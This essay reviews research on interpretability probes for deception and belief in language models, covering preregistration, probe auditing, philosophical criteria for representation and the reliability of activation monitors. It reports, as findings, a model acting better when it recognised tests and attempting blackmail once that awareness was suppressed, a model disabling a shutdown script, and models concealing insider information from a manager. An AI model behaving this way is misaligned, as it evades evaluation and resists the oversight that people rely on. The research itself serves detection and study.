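Researchers can limit their freedom to relabel a result by preregistering the study, which means recording the hypotheses, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the results. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested four explanations of what deception probes detect in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to an online summary, Kumar preregistered all four with predictions that could fail, although the paper's abstract doesn't mention preregistration.

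| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is a single direction | A probe trained on one kind of deception reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on the others | Rejected |
| It is a subspace of several directions | Several directions do much better than one | Mixed: five directions gave at least 0.90, but a permutation test found no significant subspace |
| It is a cone (all non-negative combinations of several directions) | Transfer is lopsided, and a few components can reconstruct the data | No verdict in the abstract |
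| The probe reads entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token | Scores correlate strongly with entropy, and AUROC drops once its influence is gone | Rejected: the strongest correlation was 0.454 and the largest drop 0.004 |

The entropy figures count strongly against the plausible alternative that the deception probe detects only uncertainty. This result shows how a prediction fixed in advance can test a rival label.

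Kumar's results don't rule out a single direction for deception. A probe restricted to the direction along which the data vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also scores activations along a single direction, and Kumar's ordinary probes reached at least 0.998. The restricted probe's low scores show only that the direction of greatest variation isn't the best one for this task. The failure to transfer is better evidence against a single direction. Retraining the probe at the best layer for the new data didn't help, so a poor choice of layer wasn't the cause. But a probe trained on several kinds of deception together might still find a direction they share, as happened with affirmative and negated statements.

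Kumar concludes that many weak signals, each below the threshold for significance, jointly carry the information. This explanation came from the results and wasn't one of the four, so it now needs its own test.

Kumar's most useful finding came from testing the probes on eight unusual styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion one. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the averages on the other four were 0.979 and 0.983. Evidently the larger model still had the signal, but the original training data was too narrow for the probe to find it reliably.

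The labels, however, come from system prompts that tell the model to be honest or to lie. According to the summary, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly anyway. A probe that matches these labels almost perfectly is probably detecting the instruction more than any deception in the answer. If so, training on varied styles restored the probe's ability to detect an instruction to lie.

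No result in the study could have supported that name, because it wasn't one of the four explanations. Three of them concern the geometry of deception and assume that the probe detects deception. Preregistration commits researchers to considering the rival explanations they listed, but it doesn't help them find any they missed.

### A sealed test

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asks researchers to preregister "the strongest permissible claim" along with the analysis, which amounts to preregistering the label. Sion tested whether a language model that chooses one path in a simple rule-based world also represents the path it didn't choose. Sion fixed a probe and a criterion for success, then opened the sealed test set once. The probe's accuracy on pairs of examples was 2.0%, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice, so the study did not support the label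 "represents the unchosen path".

Sion found that a probe that can identify the chosen option may be able to work out the unchosen one by elimination. To prevent this, Sion used pairs of worlds in which the model makes the same choice, the remaining options are B and C, and the activations for B and C are identical. Only the rules differ, so that B leads onwards in one world and C in the other. A decoder that receives only the choice and those activations must give the same answer in both, so it can't be right in more than half the worlds.

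Sion originally planned to count the pairs in which the decoder was right both times and compare that share with 25%, the chance of two independent coin flips both landing correctly. But if a decoder has no information about the correct answers and always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, it is either right twice or wrong twice. It therefore gets both right 50% of the time and appears to beat chance easily. Simulations revealed this flaw before Sion recorded any activations, and Sion switched to accuracy on single worlds, where chance is 50%. The decoder then scored 52.1% (*p* = 0.18). As Sion says, this doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation, because a different instrument might find one.

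### When the plan changes

Few studies go exactly to plan, so a reader also needs to know what changed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports five experiments on two open models and includes a table of deviations and corrections. The experiments mostly measure the probabilities that models give to truthful and misleading answers, not probe outputs, but a probing study could include the same kind of table.

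In one experiment, a model playing a trading agent reports to a manager after acting on an insider tip. Shkolnikov varied whether hiding the tip would save or forfeit the profits, and asked control questions to check that the models had registered this rule. Some of those checks failed. Shkolnikov still published the comparison, but doesn't interpret it as evidence that the models respond to the payoff. Other entries in the table include:

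- a reading that Shkolnikov retracted after finding that the code had matched records from different conditions
- a first run of the fifth experiment that failed its checks, which Shkolnikov reports as a failed run
- the fourth experiment, which Shkolnikov didn't preregister and whose analysis rules came after data collection had begun.

In the fourth experiment, giving the models an explicit strategy of concealment raised their preference for concealing the tip by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive. This result is marked in the table as not being a confirmed prediction, though it could easily have been presented as one. The record has one gap. The public repository leaves out the data from discarded runs, so outsiders can read why Shkolnikov discarded a run but can't check the decision.

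*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which uses probes to look for intermediate values in a calculation, has a table that gives each analysis a status. "Pre-registered" means that the thresholds were fixed before the run, and "rule before running" means that the idea for the analysis came later, but the criterion was still set before the result. The rest are exploratory analyses, pilots or re-runs. One pre-registered probe test is marked "unscorable" because its sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

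A label based on the results can be acceptable if the researcher says so. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, froze it, and applied it to the model's answers after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it stuck to a wrong one. Tran therefore called the probe a "persistence readout", where many researchers would have called it a truth probe, and wrote that the name stands for "an observed association". A later test on held-out questions confirmed the pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, gave some support for Llama-3-8B, and failed on four other models, so Tran narrowed the claim.

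### Auditing a finished probe

SIEVE, short for Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine, is a tool that one independent researcher released in 2026 for auditing probes that already exist. The user supplies the results of probing, steering and ablation experiments, including the controls and details of how the researcher scored the model's behaviour. SIEVE works in three steps:

1. It checks that the probe beats baselines that use only the text. A probe that fails gets no causal verdict.
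2. It gives a verdict on necessity, based on whether ablating the direction reduces the behaviour more than control ablations do.
3. It gives a separate verdict on sufficiency, based on whether steering along the direction produces the behaviour more than control directions do.

The verdicts come from a fixed list, which includes "confounded", "insufficient_protocol" and "causally_sufficient". Missing evidence or an unreliable measurement always leads to a weaker verdict. Users therefore can't invent a description that makes a disappointing result sound better.

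The researcher tried SIEVE on three probes. One was supposed to detect whether a model believed someone was monitoring it, and had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered this to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length made little difference, so the probe counted as confounded under SIEVE.

The refusal direction served as a positive control. Its AUROC was 0.97, against 0.59 for a text baseline, and ablating it cut refusals from 79% to 47%, so it passed the necessity test. Adding the direction raised refusals to 98%, far more than any control. But subtracting it changed refusals by 18 percentage points, about as much as subtracting an unrelated direction (17 points). SIEVE requires a direction to beat the controls both when added and when subtracted, so the refusal direction was not labelled "causally_sufficient".

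The last, Apollo Research's deception probe, beat the text baseline on data from a different source, but its developers hadn't published any steering experiments, so the verdict was "insufficient_protocol". That is fair for a causal claim, but it provides little information about how useful the probe is as a detector.

The researcher cautions that the refusal result may mean that SIEVE is properly strict, or that its sufficiency test is badly calibrated for this kind of steering. The researcher also worries that an audit can move the unexamined assumptions from the probe to the audit's own instruments, such as the method for judging whether a response is a refusal. SIEVE therefore checks those instruments too.

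SIEVE's most important limitation here is that it can't detect how someone arrived at a probe. If the developer tried many layers and kept the one that scored best on the test data, SIEVE will accept the inflated score. The researcher acknowledges doing a mild version of this with the refusal direction, choosing the best of five layers on the same data used for the reported AUROC.

### Shared review and reporting standards

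Auditing a probe also doesn't ensure that people who reuse it elsewhere will learn of flaws found later. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their different methods had made them impossible to compare.

One proposed remedy is a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and partial findings, and comment on each other's claims at any time. Successful practices would become guidelines that anyone could challenge, somewhat like Wikipedia pages. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and whether its hypotheses came before or after the results. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

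This could help a lot with relabelling. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that several honesty probes penalise disobedience, a finding that affected every later study that used those probes to measure deception. At present, the researchers who ran those studies have to come across the result themselves. But the platform is only a proposal. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users, whom they haven't yet recruited, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

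Three of the proposal's seven authors also worked on the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which sets out six standards for probing studies. Researchers should:

1. report control tasks
2. use the simplest adequate probe
3. test causal relevance with interventions
4. show results across layers as well as the best one
5. distinguish encoding from causal use
6. check that findings are stable across random seeds and data splits.

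Reporting results for every layer and several data splits would expose some of the choices that inflate scores. Under the disclosure norm that Lin and Liu proposed, papers would also state plainly whether the claim is causal. But none of the six standards requires researchers to fix the label before seeing the results or to test it against alternative labels.

The survey itself shows why that matters. In discussing Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, it correctly says that detecting information doesn't require understanding the mechanism, but it then describes the aim of a safety filter as detecting "encoded deceptive intent". MacDiarmid and colleagues had said their probe detects "defection". A probe could meet all six standards without providing any evidence of intent.

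### Do the safeguards work?

Preregistration has clearly kept some authors from conclusions they would have liked to reach. Sion's probe failed its only test. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, lists fourteen predictions and its authors' confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had split results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of features inside Gemma, reported the reverse of its main prediction, and a rule fixed in advance determined the verdict.

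These cases show that researchers who commit to predictions sometimes publish their failures. Preregistration may not be the cause, since careful researchers could be more likely to preregister. Nobody seems to have compared the labels in preregistered probing studies with those in ordinary ones.

The evidence is better for building test sets on which rival labels for a probe imply different outputs. Devbunova's rewritten user requests showed that a probe was detecting format, von Klinski's bracket test showed that probes were tracking compliance, and Jayabahu's tests of rival labels showed that probes were tracking the expected answer. In each case, the probe had looked excellent on data where the rival labels implied the same output.

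### A short protocol

A researcher who wants to build a deception probe could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. **Write down the label and its rivals.** For each, state the strongest claim that a good result would allow.
2. **Build examples on which they disagree.** The table below does this for three names.
3. **Freeze the probe.** Use separate data to settle the layer, tokens, averaging, threshold and sign.
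4. **Report every test set.** Include the failures, and list any changes to the plan.
5. **Name the probe by what survived.**

| Example | "Falsehood" probe | "Disobedience" probe | "Attempt to mislead" probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer "No" to everything, the model agrees that oxygen has the symbol O | Low | High | Low |
| In a game of "wrong answers only", the model puts Paris in Spain | High | Low | Low |
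| Told to mislead without lying, the model gives a true but misleading answer | Low | Low | High |
| Told to be honest, the model lies to the user | High | High | High |

A test set containing only lies told after an instruction to be honest, plus ordinary honest answers, couldn't distinguish between the three names. If the frozen probe scores high on the Paris example and the lie but low on the other two, it is a falsehood probe, even if its builder set out to detect deception. If its scores match none of the columns, a neutral name such as "probe 7" is the safest choice. The builder can still propose a new label that fits the pattern, but has to test it on different examples from the ones that suggested it.

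## When is a word such as "belief" or "deception" justified?

A name like "probe 7" misleads nobody, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a monitor or explain what a model did, so researchers will keep wanting to say that a model "represents", "believes" or "deceives". Philosophers have proposed conditions for using "represents" and "believes", and researchers can test most of these conditions experimentally.

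### From information to representation

Smoke carries information about fire because the two reliably occur together, but few people would say that smoke represents fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if mental representation is just carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. On that view, almost any successful probe would find a representation, even in a network with random weights. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses a stricter notion, on which a representation must also play a role that depends on its content. A system can therefore carry a lot of information about something without having a state that represents it.

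Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

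A successful probe meets the first condition. The second requires an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The model's output must then get worse in a way consistent with losing that information. For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing information about singular and plural should bring both closer to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the change would not show that it had been using that information.

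Researchers can test the third condition by trying to correct a model's mistake. Suppose BERT misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. We could edit the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Harding includes this condition because describing a model as representing something should help explain its failures as well as its successes.

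No experiment can test every plausible probe or control for every other property, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees. Harding describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. The conditions apply to parts of a model and don't establish whether the model as a whole believes anything.

### What belief adds

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like. They are the philosophers who found that early truth probes failed on negated statements. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree:

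- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right about things we expect the model to know.
- **Coherence.** A statement and its negation get opposite values, rewording makes no difference, and the representation also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the representation works across subjects.
- **Use.** The model draws on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces text.

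Accuracy is required because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. Researchers can test coherence even on questions that nobody can answer. For example, a model shouldn't be confident both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd. But as the early truth probes showed, neither accuracy nor coherence rules out rival labels such as "widely believed".

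The uniformity requirement is admittedly a practical one. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject might have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on statements about cities couldn't reveal its beliefs about medicine.

Use is the hardest to test, because a belief doesn't determine what a model will write. Models that aim to inform and models that aim to deceive both benefit from true beliefs, but they write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, we have some evidence that it was using the belief.

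They see no need for a separate misrepresentation condition, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

### Testing one truth probe

We can apply both sets of conditions to Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe, trained on statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B:

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Harding) | Met | The probe separates new true and false statements |
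| Use (Harding) | Partly met | Adding the direction moves the model's answers, but this doesn't show that only truth changed |
| Misrepresentation (Harding) | Met in principle | The edit makes the model treat false statements more like true ones; correcting the model's own mistakes would be a stricter test |
| Accuracy | Met for simple facts | These are the only statements with uncontroversial labels |
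| Coherence | Doubtful | Plain and negated statements about cities seem to have different truth directions |
| Uniformity | Doubtful | The same difference suggests that one direction won't work everywhere |
| Use (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Met for one task | The model was judging whether statements were true; evidence from other tasks, such as giving advice, is thin |

These results give fairly good support for saying that the model represents whether simple statements about cities are true, but they don't yet justify "believes". Switching to the general truth direction from *Truth is Universal* would improve coherence, because that direction works with and without negation. But researchers would have to gather the evidence for use again, and the ablations of that direction in Gemma may only have made the model less likely to answer "True".

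To say that a model "deceives", a researcher needs evidence that it aims to mislead, as well as evidence that it has a belief. One sign of such an aim would be that the model changes what it says when it is told that the listener already knows the truth. The usual deception probe, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, provides neither kind of evidence.

### Does the name matter if the probe works?

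Many people who use probes would say that these conditions are beside the point. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now recommend picking a "proxy task", a measurable task that tracks progress towards a real safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first. By this standard, the usefulness of a lie-detection probe depends on how reliably it catches lies, not on what we call it or the theory of belief behind it.

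When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted an "evaluation awareness" vector from the activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate method, did no better. The team did this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

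However, the meaning of the 8% depends on whether the vector is labelled accurately. If subtracting it stopped the model from recognising the test, the figure is evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The evidence is much weaker if the subtraction made the model less careful in general. The DeepMind team acknowledges that such side effects are difficult to rule out. It also reports that several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike this one, didn't lead it to attempt blackmail.

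Joshi and colleagues generalize this objection. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, which often fail on data unlike their training data, which they attribute to the training data not determining which features should carry over. By the same logic, a steering vector that makes a model more honest doesn't show that the model "represents honesty".

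In practice, the two sides agree more than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They tell researchers to keep asking how a proxy could differ from the real goal. Their simple methods can also show that a dramatic label is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown, and once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

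Researchers still disagree about how much testing is enough. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which assumptions must hold for a result to carry over, so that they can predict failures. The DeepMind team relies more on trying methods in varied, realistic settings. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of understanding networks fully, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

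We think the pragmatic view is right when people can check a probe's answers. If a probe flags harmful requests, someone can read the requests and count the errors, and it makes little difference whether the model "represents harm". Deception is harder to check because we often can't tell from a false answer whether the model was deceiving or mistaken. Nanda and colleagues accept that researchers must first have decent grounds for thinking their examples involve something like deception, and say it would be reasonable not to study lie detection until better examples exist. The meaning of the word therefore affects the test itself, since researchers who disagreed about whether a model playing a medieval character was lying would have scored the same probe in opposite ways.

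### Do the representations exist?

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue more fundamentally, in *Reify This*, that attempts to make AI interpretable rest on reification, which means treating an abstraction or a statistical artefact as a real thing. They compare interpretability to early research on IQ. The psychologists Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, which condenses many correlated measurements into a few components, and took the main component of people's test scores to be intelligence itself. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the method will extract components from any set of variables, and Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

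The comparison fits some probing research well. Zou and colleagues found their honesty direction with principal component analysis. This method is closely related to factor analysis and would have returned a direction whatever examples they had used. Noël made directions by flipping coins, and they scored about as well as some published "evaluation awareness" directions. Joshi and colleagues, who are interpretability researchers themselves, also warn against projecting human concepts onto unfamiliar structure, as happens when people attach meaningful labels to arbitrary clusters of words.

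The philosopher Cameron Yetman had already answered part of this objection in *Representation in large language models* (2025). Yetman agrees that almost everything correlates with everything else, and that machine-learning researchers use "representation" too loosely. But Yetman argues that an internal state does represent a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

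Requiring that information be used avoids counting every correlation as a representation. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. I use the map to find my way around, which has nothing to do with the ink supply, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. By the same reasoning, a direction that correlates with both truth and popularity doesn't automatically represent both.

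Spearman couldn't adjust a person's general intelligence and see which test scores changed, but researchers can run that kind of test on a neural network. Kenneth Li's group edited an Othello model's internal representation of the board, and the model then predicted the right moves for the edited board, even when no legal game could produce it. An artefact of the probe wouldn't have that effect. The charge of reification is therefore fair when a label rests only on a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't apply to all talk of internal representations. Weatherby and colleagues also note that AI labs disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them. That disagreement is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the representations don't exist.

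### An author who turned down "impossibility"

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) obtained a result that others might have announced as the discovery of a concept. Lee asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a real question without contradicting themselves). The statements were based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a square circle and "This sentence is false". Lee then applied linear probes to the activation just before the answer. At the best layer, a probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on families of statements held out from training. Text classifiers reached at most 0.52, and a classifier based on token count reached 0.54.

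Lee calls it "tempting" to say that the model has represented impossibility, but declines to do so for four reasons:

1. The categories came from the dataset. A square circle, a self-contradicting sentence and a ship rebuilt plank by plank are puzzling in different ways.
2. The model often ignored those differences. It labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones.
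3. The model may not use the information that the probe reads.
4. Lee also found sparse-autoencoder features that were more active for some categories, but such features needn't match human concepts.

Every coherent statement was written as a control for an incoherent one, so Lee also acknowledges that the probe might detect some trace of that role rather than coherence. Before using the name "concept", Lee would want the result to extend to new systems of rules and hold across subjects and models, and would want evidence that the structure helps cause the model's judgements.

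The restraint isn't complete, since the paper's subtitle is "Internal Representations of Contradiction and Paradox", and Lee suggests that the model "more readily represents a broad disturbance" than its particular source. "Broad disturbance" is vaguer than "impossibility", but it needs the same causal evidence. Lee does at least offer the rival explanation that the model may have learned in training to call any puzzling claim a paradox.

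### Naming a direction after its contrast set

When no concept word is justified yet, a researcher can name a direction after its contrast set, the examples that define what it separates. This is more informative than a neutral name like "probe 7", and less committal than "deception":

| Usual name | Name based on the contrast set |
|---|---|
| Truth direction | True versus false statements about cities |
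| Deception probe | Facts after an instruction to be dishonest versus honest |
| Defection probe | "No" versus "yes" after "Are you a helpful AI?" |

Nanda and colleagues come close to this practice when they compare two ways of reporting a result. They consider the statement that a feature seems to represent evaluation awareness to be weaker evidence than the statement that steering with a "vector made from eval-related prompts" increases blackmail. The second description would still be accurate if the vector affected something other than awareness.

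A name such as "facts after an instruction to be dishonest versus honest" makes confounds easier to spot, because readers can see from it that the probe might be detecting the instruction.

The contrast set alone doesn't fully identify a direction. Two honesty probes trained on almost the same examples gave very different results on von Klinski's characters, so the name or its first definition should also include the model, the layer and the fitting method. Long names are also easy to shorten, and a later paper might turn this one back into "deception probe". Once researchers have good causal evidence and have tested rival explanations, an ordinary concept word is better. Calling the Othello directions "mine" and "yours" is more informative than describing the training examples.

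### When people rely on the name

A misleading name does the most harm when someone has to decide how much to trust a monitor. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches half of the deceptive responses while flagging 1% of the honest ones. Such a detector would be better than any of the six that Al Zami's group compared. In a million responses, it would catch 500 deceptive ones, miss another 500, and wrongly flag 9,990 honest ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be right.

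Such a detector could still help people choose which responses to examine more closely. But a manager who knows it only as a "deception detector" might reasonably assume that a response it doesn't flag is honest, or that one it does flag is probably a lie. Calling it "a screen for possible dishonesty" and publishing its error rates would make those assumptions less likely.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey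 says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
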